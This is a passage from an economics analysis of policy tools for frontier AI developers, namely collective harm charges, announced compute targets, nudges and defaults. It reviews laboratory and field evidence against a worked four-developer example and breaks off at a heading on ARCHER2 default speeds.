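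The scaled-down charge relies on cooperation, so *Is the "average Pigouvian tax" robust to the size of the group* (Sarr, Bchir and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it still worked in larger groups. The researchers recruited 160 students in Strasbourg, divided the usual rate by the number of people in the group, and let the groups talk every four rounds. Students chose the best level of pollution 79% of the time in groups of four and 60% of the time in groups of eight.

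Group size was probably not the only reason. A student who cut back alone would have earned 22% less in the small groups and 32% less in the large ones than if everyone had acted selfishly. When Sarr and colleagues reduced this loss to 10%, groups of eight complied 85% of the time. The statistical evidence for a difference between the large groups with 32% and 10% losses was fairly weak (*p* = 0.07), but it suggests a problem for AI. Four leading developers would make a small group, but one that slowed down alone could lose customers and its technical lead, which might reduce its earnings by far more than 32%.

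Groups also seem to need an easy way to talk. Sarr (2013) found that students who had to pay to communicate chose not to. In *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms*, Suter, Vossler and Poe (2009) found that the distribution of firm sizes changed how groups behaved, although existing theory suggested it should not. Some outcomes in groups with firms of unequal size were desirable and others were not, so results from identical players may be a poor guide to an industry in which one developer is much larger than the rest.

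*Empowering neighbors versus imposing regulations* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2013) compared a formal penalty for exceeding a group target with a system in which players could pay to punish each other after seeing what each had emitted. Palm-Forster and colleagues report that the formal penalty was significantly better at meeting the target. Peer punishment also requires members to know who did what, and AI developers often would not know this.

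In all these experiments the organisers told students how the charge worked and counted pollution reliably. The results show that people can respond sensibly to a collective charge once they understand it. They provide little evidence of how a company would respond if it did not know its own effect on the total.

### When firms anticipate the regulator

The experiments above used fixed rates. Karp examined a regulator that raises the rate when total pollution is above a target and lowers it when pollution is below it. The regulator does not need to know what pollution is worth to the firms, since it can adjust the rate until pollution meets the target.

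Firms that see this coming have a second reason to cut back, because lower pollution today means a lower rate tomorrow. The reason is stronger under a collective charge, since each firm pays the rate on everyone's pollution. A lower rate is therefore enough to keep the group at its target. Karp's model has *n* identical firms with a discount rate of *r*. Let *X* be the target and *s* the fixed rate that would achieve it, and let α be the speed at which the regulator adjusts the rate. In the long run, unless it reaches zero first, the rate settles at:

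- *s* − α*X* ÷ (*rn*) for an individual tax
- *s* − α*X* ÷ *r* for a collective charge.

If the target for the four developers' total compute were 32 units, *s* would be 2. At a discount rate of 10% a year and an adjustment speed of 0.006, the individual tax settles at 1.52, and each developer pays 12.2 on its own 8 units. The collective charge settles at 0.08, and each developer pays 2.6 on all 32 units. Developers would then prefer the collective charge, even though each also pays for the others' compute. At an adjustment speed of 0.003, they would prefer the individual tax, which costs each developer 14.1, compared with 33.3 under the collective charge.

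In *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies* (2013), Vossler, Suter and Poe tested this kind of adjustment with 160 students at the University of Tennessee. They varied the starting tax rate, the speed of adjustment, and whether the tax was individual or collective. In later rounds, groups met the target on average in every version, but the final rates differed widely. The best explanation was that some players looked ahead and others considered only the current round. A regulator could therefore expect to reach its target, but would not know in advance how much developers would have to pay.

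### Why governments rarely use collective charges

The usual objection to charging everyone is that it is unfair. A farmer who spends heavily on cleaner methods may still have to pay because the neighbours did nothing, or because heavy rain washed more fertiliser into the lake. Palm-Forster and colleagues add that American policy has traditionally paid farmers to pollute less instead of charging them for pollution, so they tested withdrawing an existing subsidy, which might be easier to pass than a new tax. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to withdraw government contracts or publicly funded compute, which would not affect a developer that received neither.

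People may accept a collective charge if an individual tax would be worse for them. In *On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism*, Boun My, Cochard and Ziegelmeyer (2007) let players choose between a game with a collective charge and a sure payment, which represented the most profit they could make under an individual tax. They concluded that polluters might prefer the collective charge if the individual tax was very costly for them, for example because of expensive inspections. AI developers might also prefer a collective charge if an individual tax meant opening their models and records to the state.

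Collective charges also suit only groups small enough for each member to notice its own effect on the total. Karp points out that millions of motorists would each treat total pollution as fixed and see the charge as a bill they could do nothing about. The farms around one lake may be few enough. AI developers meet this condition better than most farmers do.

Florida has the best-known precedent. Under the Everglades Forever Act, a land tax on farmers rises automatically if the area as a whole fails to reduce its phosphorus enough. Karp also mentions a policy for Lake Okeechobee that taxes dairies if the water misses its quality goals. In both cases a public measurement determines the bill, and nobody has to trace the pollution to a particular farm. But the increase in the land tax may not equal the damage done by the extra phosphorus, so the Everglades tax is a collective charge whose rate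 may be wrong. Karp, like Millock and Salanié, cites the Everglades tax as an example and does not measure how much pollution it prevented.

The United States covers rare and very large nuclear losses through the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor operators to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors pay a retrospective premium, up to a fixed limit per reactor, even if the accident happened at another company's reactor. Operators have accepted this for decades, and it gives each of them a financial interest in the others' safety.

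The premium gives operators only a weak incentive, though. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so an operator with one reactor would pay only about a hundredth of the costs above the insured amount. The 0.25 charge in the example is similarly weak and works only if the group cooperates. The premium exists mainly to compensate victims, and it does not address untraceable harm, since everyone would know which reactor had failed.

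### Measuring the total harm from AI

Regulators cannot measure harm from AI the way sensors measure pollution in a lake. They could add up the losses from cyberattacks, but they would then have to determine which attacks used AI and how much worse AI had made them. The hurried safety testing described earlier is even harder to measure, because it does no visible harm until an accident happens.

Random errors in measured total harm weaken a charge that applies only above a threshold. Suppose ordinary crime makes measured harm 20 too high or 20 too low, with equal probability. With a threshold of 60, developers near the optimum pay for extra harm only when the figure is too high, so on average they pay half the intended rate. They then use 9.5 and 8.5 units, and true harm rises to 70. The regulator can restore the right choices by lowering the threshold to 40. Each developer then pays 40 when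 the figure is too high and nothing when it is too low, although its conduct is the same in both cases.

A regulator could instead base the charge on total compute, which it can estimate from chip sales. If each developer paid 2 for every unit of the group's compute above 32, each of the four would use 8 units, as under the uniform compute tax. The regulator would not need to know each developer's compute, as long as it could exclude chips sold for other purposes. But like the uniform tax, this charge would not reflect differences in harm per unit, so it would lose the main advantage of charging for harm.

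### Catastrophes and delayed harm

For a catastrophe, the limit on what developers can pay matters more than the difficulty of measuring each one's contribution. Suppose each unit a careless developer uses carries a 3-in-10,000 chance of a loss of 10,000, for an expected harm of 3. If the developer owns only 100, its expected loss is at most 0.03 per unit, and it uses 9.97 units instead of 7. Making all four developers pay would raise 400 for the victims instead of 100, but each developer's incentive to use less would be as weak as before.

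The cap on the lost subsidy in Palm-Forster and colleagues' experiment had the same form. It did little damage because 400 dollars covered almost 8 units of excess pollution, so students could still save money by cutting back. In a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt every developer, they would all be far past the point where cutting back saves money. The state could collect money in advance based on its estimate of the total risk, but it would be charging for a forecast, which developers could dispute.

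Delayed harm weakens the charge somewhat. If harm of 3 appears after five years, a developer that discounts the future at 10% a year treats the charge for it as about 1.9 today. Charging interest from the date of the conduct would correct this if the regulator could establish that date, but it would not help if the developer had closed before the harm appeared. Delay also makes it unclear which developers should pay. A company that started last year might have to pay for harm from models that others released before it existed. If the charge applied only to companies active when the harm began, the regulator would need to know that date, and it might not know it for a stolen model or a hidden flaw in widely used software.

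### Developers outside the group, and paying for others

Unlike the polluters of a lake, developers who contribute to the same harm can be anywhere in the world. If one of the careless developers is abroad and pays no charge, it uses 10 units and does harm of 30. The charge still leads the other three to choose the correct amounts, which are 9, 9 and 7 units. But total harm is 69, and each of the three pays 9 because of a company that their government does not control.

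Developers would also have a reason to leave, because a careful developer keeps 40.5 if it stays and 50 if it moves abroad. After it leaves, it uses 10 units, total harm rises to 70, and the two that remain pay 10 each. The regulator could raise the threshold to allow for foreign harm, but it would need to know the size of that harm. Models that anyone can download cause a similar problem, because people who run them on their own hardware add to total harm without belonging to the group.

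A developer could use the charge to hurt its competitors. Starting from the optimum, a careless developer that uses 10 units instead of 7 gains 4.5 in private benefit and pays 9, so it loses 4.5. But each of the other three also pays 9. A rich company might accept that loss to drain a weaker competitor's funds, especially if nobody could prove that it had caused the increase. Students in the laboratory experiments had no such motive, because they earned nothing from their partners' losses.

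Careful developers have the strongest complaint, because in that case each does harm of 9 and pays 9 for someone else's excess, though its own harm has not changed. A government might find the charge easier to defend as a penalty that applies only if developers fail to meet a target voluntarily. It could also limit the charge to harm that investigators have tried and failed to trace, so that a developer whose part in an attack is known pays for that attack alone.

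## Can an announced target do the work of a tax without individual data?

A regulator can impose a collective charge without tracing harm to each developer, but careful developers can then pay for harm that careless ones cause. An announced target avoids this problem because it charges nobody, but developers are free to ignore it. In theory, a target can outperform a tax because people who feel guilty about missing it restrain themselves without inspection. In laboratory tests, however, taxes have changed behaviour more. The developers who respond to a target also may not be the ones who do the most harm.

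### The argument for a target

Galle (2013), in *Tax, Command -- or Nudge?*, defended nudges against economists and lawyers who had dismissed them for raising no revenue and lacking the informational benefits of a tax. A firm that pays a tax to continue an activity shows that the activity is worth at least that much to it. Galle argued that nudges can outperform fines, Pigouvian taxes and subsidies in some contexts, and applied the argument to climate change, retirement savings and New York City's cap on the size of soft drinks. He added that the same reasoning may favour some traditional limits over taxes.

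Ouvrard and Spaeter (2016), in *Environmental Incentives*, used a mathematical model in which people can give up part of their income to reduce pollution, but all give too little. The regulator can tax the shortfall or tell each person what contribution would be best for society. Those who give less than the announced amount then feel psychological discomfort. Ouvrard and Spaeter concluded that the announcement works better than the tax under some conditions. It is also much cheaper to run, and the regulator does not need to know what anyone contributes.

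### How guilt works like a price

Ouvrard (2016), in *Les nudges dans la régulation environnementale*, his doctoral thesis, sets out the model in full. Each person earns *w*, contributes *a* and spends the rest. Pollution is

*P* = *eY* − *b*(*A*)

where *Y* is total output, *e* is the uncertain share of it that turns into pollution, and *b*(*A*) is the reduction that everyone's contributions, *A*, achieve together. Pollution harms a person by *d*(*P*, *s*). The letter *s* stands for sensitivity to the environment, which may come from conviction or from a physical weakness such as a lung disease. One more unit of pollution hurts a sensitive person more.

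People in the model also underestimate the risk because they do not fully trust the regulator's forecast. If *e* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.05 and 1, the true chance that it is below 0.5 is 47%. Under one of the thesis's formulas, a person whose trust is 0.6, where 1 is complete trust, puts that chance at 62.5%.

Without any policy, each person contributes until one more unit costs as much in lost consumption as it saves in harm from pollution:

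*u*′(*w* − *a*) = *b*′(*A*) × E[*d*′]

Here *u*′ is the value of a little more consumption, *d*′ is the harm to that person from a little more pollution, and E is the average according to the person's own beliefs. The equation omits the benefit to everyone else, so people contribute less than *a*\*, the amount that is best for society.

Once the regulator announces *a*\*, anyone below it also feels guilty, and contributing one more unit reduces that guilt by some amount *m*:

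*u*′(*w* − *a*) = *b*′(*A*) × E[*d*′] + *m*

Guilt therefore works like a tax whose rate varies from person to person. Ouvrard and Spaeter assume that *m* is higher for more sensitive people. An actual tax on the shortfall charges people who contribute equally the same amount, however much each cares.

In one of the thesis's numerical examples, two people should each contribute 1.35. Without any policy, the more sensitive person, who is also more optimistic about pollution, contributes 0.83, and the other contributes 0.88. A tax of 0.25 on each unit of shortfall raises these amounts to 0.93 and 1.02, while the announcement raises both to 0.94. The announcement works slightly better than the tax on the sensitive person, but total contributions are higher under the tax, at 1.95 compared with 1.88. Both totals are well below the ideal of 2.70. Ouvrard had to choose how strong the guilt would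 be, so the example shows that a target could rival a tax if people were conscientious enough, but not whether they are.

### What the regulator still has to know

To apply the tax in Ouvrard and Spaeter's model, the regulator must know both *a*\* and each person's actual contribution, but the target requires only *a*\*. For AI, the contribution would be compute that a developer gives up, so a regulator could announce a target without meters, tax returns or access to cloud providers' records.

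This advantage shrinks when the alternative is an ordinary compute tax collected from suppliers, because that tax does not require the regulator to know who used what either. In the four-developer example, the regulator needs to know only the average harm per unit to set the uniform tax of 2, but it must also know how much developers value compute to announce the matching target of 8 units. Like a ceiling, the target would be too strict if developers valued compute more than the regulator expected. Frontier developers' demand for compute has grown quickly, so a target that was right one year could be badly wrong the next.

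According to Ouvrard, calculating the best contribution requires knowing how people perceive the risk and how sensitive they are, but not which person has which traits. His regulator counts harm as people perceive it. In his examples, the best contribution falls from 1.73 to 1.35 when both people become more optimistic and nothing else changes. A regulator that used this method for AI would ask less of developers if the public came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI was safe.

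Ouvrard also acknowledges that the model leaves out mistrust of the target itself. People in the model who discount the regulator's pollution forecast still accept its view of what they should contribute. But a developer that thinks the government exaggerates the danger from AI would probably think the target too strict as well.

### Testing the model in Strasbourg

Boun My and Ouvrard (2017), in *Nudge and Tax in an Environmental Public Goods Experiment*, tested a simplified version of the model with 144 participants. Each answered 28 questions about their environmental habits, and the researchers used the scores to form groups of four that were less or more environmentally sensitive. In each of 15 rounds, every participant divided 10 tokens between a private account and a shared account that reduced pollution for the whole group. Investing all 40 tokens in the shared account was best for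 the group.

Some groups played without any policy. Others saw a message at the start of each round saying that investing 10 tokens each was best for the environment and their group. A third set paid a tax of about 0.49 on each token they held back.

| Average tokens invested per group, out of 40 | No policy | Announced target | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive groups | 18.62 (6 groups) | 13.21 (6 groups) | 24.98 (4 groups) |
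| More sensitive groups | 21.31 (5 groups) | 24.37 (5 groups) | 30.98 (6 groups) |

The tax raised contributions in both kinds of group (*p* = 0.042 and 0.008). Over the whole game, the message had no statistically significant effect in either, though in the more sensitive groups it raised contributions during the first seven rounds (*p* = 0.012) before the effect faded. Boun My and Ouvrard suggest sending a new message when the effect fades, but they did not test this.

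The direct comparison between tax and message is weak because each cell has only four to six groups. Contributions were higher under the tax, but the *p*-values of 0.07 and 0.06 are slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, and Boun My and Ouvrard describe this as little evidence that the tax does better. The evidence is somewhat stronger for welfare, which was higher under the tax than under the message in both kinds of group (*p* = 0.020 and 0.035).

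The message may have lowered welfare in the less sensitive groups. Those that saw it achieved 44% of the possible welfare gain, compared with 63% for those with no policy (*p* = 0.055). Boun My and Ouvrard suggest that urging people to support something they care little about may make them care even less. The message also made these groups' contributions harder to predict, with a typical difference from the average of 59%, compared with 24% without a policy.

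The results support the model's central assumption that more sensitive people respond more to a target. But the game also paid the two kinds of participant differently. The more sensitive ones lost an extra 12.9 points for each unit of pollution, so without a policy a selfish player would have invested 3 tokens in their groups and nothing in the others. The more sensitive participants had more money at stake as well as greener habits, and the experiment cannot show which of the two made them respond.

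Optimism, the other trait in the model, had no detectable effect on contributions. The researchers measured it after the game with a questionnaire of only moderate reliability, so this is a weak test of whether mistrustful people give less.

The published version, *Nudge and tax in an environmental public goods experiment* (2019), recommends aiming such nudges at specific individuals. This undermines much of the case for a target, because a regulator would need private information about each developer to find out which ones were sensitive, and sensitivity is harder to observe than compute.

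### Does a target add anything to a tax that is too low?

Governments often set environmental taxes below the harm they are meant to correct because higher taxes are unpopular. The same could happen with a compute tax, and a public target might then make up part of the difference. Caffera, Chávez and colleagues tested this idea with 200 university students in Montevideo in *The complementarity of low taxes and pro-social guidelines* (2025).

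The students played in groups of five, each choosing to produce up to 10 units. Every unit earned its producer money but cost each member of the group 2 pesos, so it did 8 pesos of harm to the other four. A selfish student would produce 10 units, but the group earned most if everyone produced 5. After five rounds without a policy, each group played five more with a tax of 5 pesos per unit, a message that 5 units each was best for the group, or both. The tax was a little over half of the 8 pesos needed to match the harm to the others.

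Average production was 7.45 units without a policy, 7.13 with the message, 6.31 with the tax and 6.43 with both. Caffera and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for repeated choices by the same student, and adding the message to the tax again made no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.84).

| Estimated fall in units produced per student | Message | Tax | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
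| All students | 0.47 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Economics, science and engineering students | 0.29 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Students of other subjects | about 1 | about 1 | 0.45 |

The effects may depend on what students study. Economics, science and engineering students, whom the researchers treat as more profit-minded, cut back much less in response to the message. Adding it to the tax may have helped slightly for them, though the extra 0.18 units could be chance. Students of other subjects responded to the message as much as to the tax, but combining the two seemed to work less well than using either alone. These comparisons use small samples, and the 0.45 is significant only at the 10% level.

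No group played all ten rounds without a policy, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of each policy from the effect of time. Cooperation in games like this one usually declines over time, which would make every policy look weaker than it was. This problem affects the comparison between the tax alone and the tax with the message less, because both were used in the same rounds.

### Crowding out

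Caffera and colleagues attribute the result to crowding out, in which people become less willing to act from conscience once they are paid or taxed for the same act. A tax may make a moral question look like a commercial one, or take away the satisfaction of having chosen to do the right thing.

They estimate the size of this guilt from the students' choices. Producing 7.45 units instead of 10 suggests that students acted as if each extra unit cost them 3.9 pesos in guilt. If the tax had left this guilt intact, students would have faced a total deterrent of 8.9 pesos per unit and produced about 5 units. They produced 6.31 instead, as if the guilt had fallen by 77% to about 0.9 pesos. On this reading, the tax of 5 pesos raised the total deterrent by only about 2, and the message could not restore the guilt that the tax had removed.

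Some of what looks like conscience in the first five rounds may instead have been confusion, in which case there was less guilt for the tax to crowd out. Without a policy, entirely selfish students would produce 10 units, the most the game allowed, so anyone who made a mistake could only produce too little. Under the tax, they would produce 6 or 7 units, which is close to what happened.

Crowding out matters most when a tax is low. Suppose the two careful developers in the four-developer example feel guilt of 1 per unit, equal to the harm they do per unit, and so use 9 units without any policy. A tax of 0.5 that eliminated the guilt would raise their use to 9.5 units. The tax would still reduce the total welfare loss from 9 to 6.5, not counting the guilt itself, because the careless developers would cut their use from 10 units to 9.5.

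Other experiments that combined taxes or rewards with information have had mixed results. Caffera and colleagues report that Panzone and colleagues (2021) combined a tax with a reminder about the environment and found that the two effects simply added up. Maris and colleagues (2024) found that a payment and a message reinforced each other in recruiting volunteers to restore nature. In a study of shopping by Ambec and colleagues, traffic-light labels cut the carbon footprint of an average basket only when combined with a high tax. The high tax did not work alone, and the labels could not make up for a tax that was too low. Dolan and Metcalfe (2015) found that comparing households with one another reduced electricity use, but not when the comparison came with a reward.

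Boun My and Ouvrard describe earlier tests of suggested contributions without a tax. The suggestions helped when group members valued the shared benefit differently, but not when they all valued it equally. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since developers differ a great deal. However, Oxoby and Spraggon (2007) added a suggestion to financial incentives based on a group's total pollution, which resemble the collective charges discussed earlier, and found that the suggestion had no significant effect.

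A mild policy can also weaken political support for a stronger one. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein report six experiments in which offering a default that put people on green energy reduced support for a carbon tax. They think the default gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Support recovered when the researchers disclosed how little the default would achieve and played down the perceived cost of the tax. A government that announced a compute target before legislating would be wise to publish an estimate of the target's likely effect.

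### Which developers respond in the four-developer example

Suppose the regulator announces a target of 8 units for every developer. A developer that feels guilt of 1 for each unit above the target stops at 9 units, and one that feels guilt of 2 or more stops at 8. The table assumes that each developer either feels enough guilt to comply fully or feels none.

| Developers that comply | Units used by each careful and each careless developer | Total compute | Harm to others | Welfare loss |
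|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 10 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Careful only | 8 and 10 | 36 | 76 | 10 |
| Careless only | 10 and 8 | 36 | 68 | 2 |
| All four | 8 and 8 | 32 | 64 | 2 |

If only the careful developers comply, compute falls by 10% and harm by 5%, but society is no better off. Their compute does harm of 1 per unit, so the best level for them is 9 units. The target moves them from 10 units to 8, which is just as far from that level. If only the careless developers comply, the target works as well as the uniform tax of 2.

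A regulator that could see only total compute would see it fall from 40 units to 36 in both cases. It could announce the target without individual data, but it would need that data, or at least a measure of total harm, to find out whether the target had reduced harm.

The unhelpful case is more likely if developers are careful because they care about harm to others. A company that tests its models thoroughly out of this concern would also respect a public target, while a company that skips the tests would probably ignore the target too. But a developer that cares about harm can also be careless because it mistakenly believes its models are safe. Such a developer resembles the sensitive optimist in Ouvrard's numerical example, for whom the target did slightly better than the tax. However, it must trust the government's judgement enough to follow the target, even though it already disagrees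 with the government about the risk.

The regulator could announce a rule instead of a number, such as asking each developer to stop when another unit of compute would be worth less to the developer than the harm that unit would do. Developers that followed the rule and knew their own harm would choose 9 and 7 units, and the regulator would not need to know which were careless or how much they valued compute. Developers would not gain by lying because they would not have to report anything. If both careless developers wrongly believed their harm was 1 per unit, the welfare loss would be 4, which is less than half the loss without a policy but twice the loss under the uniform tax.

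These figures leave out the guilt itself. If both careless developers felt guilt of 1 per unit above the target of 8, they would use 9 units each, and the loss would be 5 if the careful ones did not respond. Each careless developer would also feel guilt of 1. The state can spend a tax payment, but guilt benefits nobody, so counting it raises the loss to 7. Ambec, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Taxing and nudging to reduce carbon emissions*, estimate this kind of loss for consumers when a label steers them away from what they would otherwise have bought.

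### Founders, staff and investors

A company has no conscience, so a target can work only through the people who influence its decisions. The experiments provide little evidence about this because each participant decided alone and spent their own earnings. An executive who exceeds a compute target shares responsibility with colleagues and shareholders, and may feel less guilty than someone who decides alone. The closest evidence on profit-minded people is the weak response of economics, science and engineering students in Montevideo, but students may respond differently from executives.

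Founders who control their company come closest to the person in Ouvrard and Spaeter's model. They know how much compute the company uses and can cut back without proving anything to anyone. A regulator could therefore rely on a founder's conscience without collecting any data. But the result would depend on a few people, and it could change suddenly if one of them left or lost control of the board.

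Staff who object to exceeding the target can make it expensive for their company to do so. Suppose engineers dislike working for a company that exceeds the target, and their resignations and demands for higher pay cost it 2 for every unit above 8. The company would then stop at 8 units even if its directors felt no guilt. This pressure requires staff to know the company's total compute, and many may not. It is also likely to be weakest at careless companies, because the people who care most about safety may have left or never applied.

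Investors are more likely to respond to the prospect of lawsuits or stricter laws than to guilt. A published target could matter to them as a sign of what a future law might require. They would also need to know how much compute each company used.

An announced target therefore spares the regulator from collecting individual data only when the people who feel guilty already know what their company does. Decisions in the Montevideo experiment were confidential, so Caffera and colleagues attribute the message's effect to something like guilt and rule out shame. If a compute target relied on shame before investors, customers or the public, someone would have to publish each developer's figures, and the regulator would again need the individual data the target was meant to replace.

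The example suggests one reason why even a mild conscience might be enough to make a developer comply. A developer that cuts back from 10 units to 8 gives up a private benefit of only 2, because the last units are worth little to it. If the developer is careless, the same cut prevents harm of 6. But the example leaves out rivalry, which could make the loss from complying far larger than 2, and a founder willing to accept the small loss might refuse the large one.

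## How large are the effects of nudges and defaults beside those of prices?

The average nudge changes household behaviour about as much as a noticeable rise in price. Nudges are therefore good value for a government with little money, but they rarely replace a tax when most of the damage falls on other people. Defaults work best when the choice matters little to the person making it. Records from supercomputing centres suggest that users leave power-saving defaults on for ordinary work but often switch them off when speed matters.

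### Measuring a nudge as a price change

Laboratory experiments that compare a message with a tax each show what happens in one invented game. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices in household markets for electricity, water, cigarettes, alcohol and flu vaccination. The nudges include reminders, defaults, information, goals and comparisons with neighbours, but not payments, legal mandates, medication or therapy.

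To compare the two kinds of policy, they calculate an equivalent price change, which is the change in price that would have the same effect as the nudge:

equivalent price change = effect of the nudge ÷ price elasticity

Electricity nudges cut use by 4.75% on average. The average price elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%, is 0.45, so a price rise of about 11% (4.75 ÷ 0.45) would cut use by the same amount. At an American price of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is a tax of about 1.4 cents.

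| Market | Average effect of a nudge | Price elasticity | Equivalent price change | Yearly gain per person or household: nudge | Yearly gain: best tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less used | 0.45 | 11% tax | $104 | $744 |
| Water | 6.5% less used | 0.38 | 17% tax | $23 | $26 |
| Cigarettes | about 14% less smoked | 0.49 | 28% tax | $104 | $69 |
| Alcohol | 19% less drunk | 0.57 | 34% tax | $196 | $278 |
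| Flu vaccination | 35% more vaccinations | 0.33 | 104% subsidy | $28 | $61 |

A nudge can look strong when expressed as an equivalent tax simply because people respond weakly to prices. If developers' price elasticity of demand for compute were 0.1, a nudge that cut their use by only 1% would have the same effect as a 10% tax. Making this conversion for compute would require a good estimate of how developers respond to its price.

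### Why nudges win per dollar and taxes win overall

An electricity nudge produces benefits of about $2.03 for each dollar the government spends on it, a net gain of $1.03. When a small electricity tax raises a dollar, the people affected lose 34 cents after counting the reduced damage, so society gains 66 cents. The nudge's estimated net gain is larger, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out that the two are equal. List and colleagues also compare the change in behaviour per dollar, and nudges do better in all five markets. But that comparison counts tax revenue as a cost, even though the government still has the money.

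The ranking changes when they compare the total gain from each policy. They estimate that the best electricity tax is about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, of which about 19 cents reflects climate damage and the rest households' own mistakes. The average nudge has the same effect as a 1.4-cent tax and cannot easily be made stronger. The tax produces a gain of $744 per household a year, about seven times the nudge's $104. Adding the nudge to the tax raises the gain by only $2.

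The four-developer example works in the same way. Suppose a nudge has the same effect as a tax of 0.2 per unit, a tenth of the best uniform tax. Each developer then uses 9.8 units instead of 10, and welfare rises by about 1.5, compared with 8 under the best tax. The nudge achieves nearly a fifth of the gain with a tenth of the strength because developers first give up the compute they value least. It is worth using if it costs almost nothing, but it misses about four-fifths of the gain from the tax.

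The seven-to-one ratio for electricity is less certain than the ranking. The calculation assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, so a 20-cent tax on a 13-cent price would cut electricity use by about 69%. If the elasticity stayed at 0.45, use would fall by about 34%, and the gain from the tax would be roughly $460. The ratio could also be too low, because the formula for total welfare omits the cost of delivering the nudge, which averages $54 per household in the studies that report it. If that cost recurs every year, the nudge's gain falls by about half.

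*Judging Nudging* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the research, gives a simple rule for predicting whether a nudge or a tax will do more good. Nudges do better when the variation in people's mistakes is larger than the harm people do to others. A nudge can help the people who make the largest mistakes, whereas a uniform tax treats everyone alike. Smokers do much of the harm to themselves, which helps explain why nudges do better for cigarettes. The harm from frontier compute falls largely on outsiders, so by this rule a tax should usually do more good than a nudge.

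Even the result for cigarettes depends on the nudge fully correcting smokers' mistakes. List and colleagues tested this using experiments by Allcott and others, in which labels corrected about 44% of people's mistakes about cars and 17% of those about sugary drinks. With the lower figure, the tax outperforms the nudge for cigarettes too, as prices still do in the other four markets. A nudge can also do harm where a tax is already high enough. American cigarette taxes average $3.01 a pack, almost exactly the estimated best rate, and adding the nudge would reduce welfare by $6.40 per smoker a year.

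People who respond little to prices may also respond little to nudges. In the electricity studies that tested both, groups that responded more to prices also responded more to nudges (a correlation of 0.64). If developers behaved similarly, adding a nudge to a compute tax would mostly affect those that the tax had already restrained. However, List and colleagues found only 21 usable pairs of estimates for electricity and cigarettes combined, and none came from firms.

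### Publication bias and effects at scale

Journals are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked than of nudges that failed. List and colleagues found signs of this bias in research on electricity, cigarettes and vaccination. They compared the number of results just above and just below the usual threshold for statistical significance, and estimated that nudge studies were about 1.64 times as likely to be published if their results were significant. The figure for price studies was 1.59. They then gave the non-significant studies more weight to correct for the bias.

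The correction changed most of the central estimates very little, but it considerably increased the uncertainty and substantially reduced the benefit per dollar of cigarette nudges. Most central estimates may have changed little partly because the bias is similar for nudges and prices. Dividing an exaggerated nudge effect by an exaggerated price effect can still give about the right ratio.

Results from larger field studies are more modest. *Nudging as an Environmental Policy Instrument* (Carlsson, Gravert and colleagues, 2019) reviewed field experiments on environmental nudges, excluding those with small samples, and found that most reductions in electricity and water use were between 1% and 5%. An electricity nudge with a 2% effect would have the same effect as a price rise of 4.4%, or about 0.6 cents, which is less than half the average in the newer research. List and colleagues themselves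 cite DellaVigna and Linos's (2022) study of two government nudge units as evidence that effects often look small once governments use nudges at scale.

Effects can also fade. In one study in the review, a Japanese appeal to save electricity worked only in the short run. A government that relied on a successful pilot with a few hundred people could therefore expect too much from a national programme, even if the pilot was run honestly and competently.

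### The charge that light measures displace strong ones

Connolly, Loewenstein and Chater (2025) argue that policymakers favour light behavioural measures for large problems that may need stricter regulation through prices. Chater and Loewenstein had earlier written, in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, that corporate opponents of regulation and taxation have long drawn attention to individuals' behaviour instead of the system around them. The experiments described above, in which a green-energy default reduced support for a carbon tax, show one way this could happen.

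List and colleagues think their results support the concern that nudges displace taxes. A government that chose the electricity nudge instead of the best tax would give up $640 per household a year. But their figures measure the cost of displacement, not how often it happens. American taxes on household electricity average only 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the research cannot show whether they would be higher without nudges. Where a tax has no chance of passing, the alternative to the nudge is doing nothing, so the nudge may well be worth having.

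The risk for compute is greatest if a developer offers a power-saving setting or a public pledge as proof that a tax is unnecessary. A government could guard against this by deciding in advance how large a reduction it needs and legislating if the voluntary measure falls short.

### How defaults work

Carlsson and colleagues give several reasons why people stick with a default. They may take it as advice from somebody who knows more, or put off the decision and so keep it. They may also compare other options with the default and give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain. Changing a setting also takes some effort, though people often keep a default even when changing it would be very easy.

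In one study, researchers set printers to print double-sided by default, which cut paper use by about 15%. The effect was just as large 28 weeks later, while a written appeal to save paper had no significant effect. In another study, 5.6% of customers bought a green-energy contract when the supplier had preselected it, compared with 0.6% when they had to select it themselves.

Defaults can also fail. When researchers lowered the default temperature on thermostats by one degree, rooms were cooler at first, but the effect disappeared and then reversed within weeks. People who felt cold had a reason to learn how the thermostat worked. In a field experiment with people experienced in carbon offsetting, the default did not affect whether they paid to offset their flights.

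A frontier developer is more like the experienced travellers than like somebody printing a memo. Its engineers know more about its models than a regulator does, so they have little reason to treat a default as expert advice. Deciding how much compute to use is also part of somebody's job. And changing a setting takes about the same effort however much money is at stake. A household may reasonably ignore a default that wastes $20 a year, but a company that loses $20 million to one will pay someone to change it.

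In the four-developer example, suppose each developer gets 8 units unless it asks for more. Going to 10 units is worth 2 to each developer, so they will all ask unless the burden of asking exceeds 2. If two keen developers have a marginal benefit of 12 − *x*, they gain 8 by leaving the default, so they will leave first. A default therefore has the opposite weakness to a ceiling, because it restrains everyone except the developers that most want compute. If those developers are also the most dangerous, the default will fail to limit the most harmful use.

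However, inertia can affect companies too. A developer has thousands of minor settings that nobody has time to review, and some of them affect outsiders. Supercomputing centres provide evidence of how expert users treat such settings.

### Lower default speeds on ARCHER2

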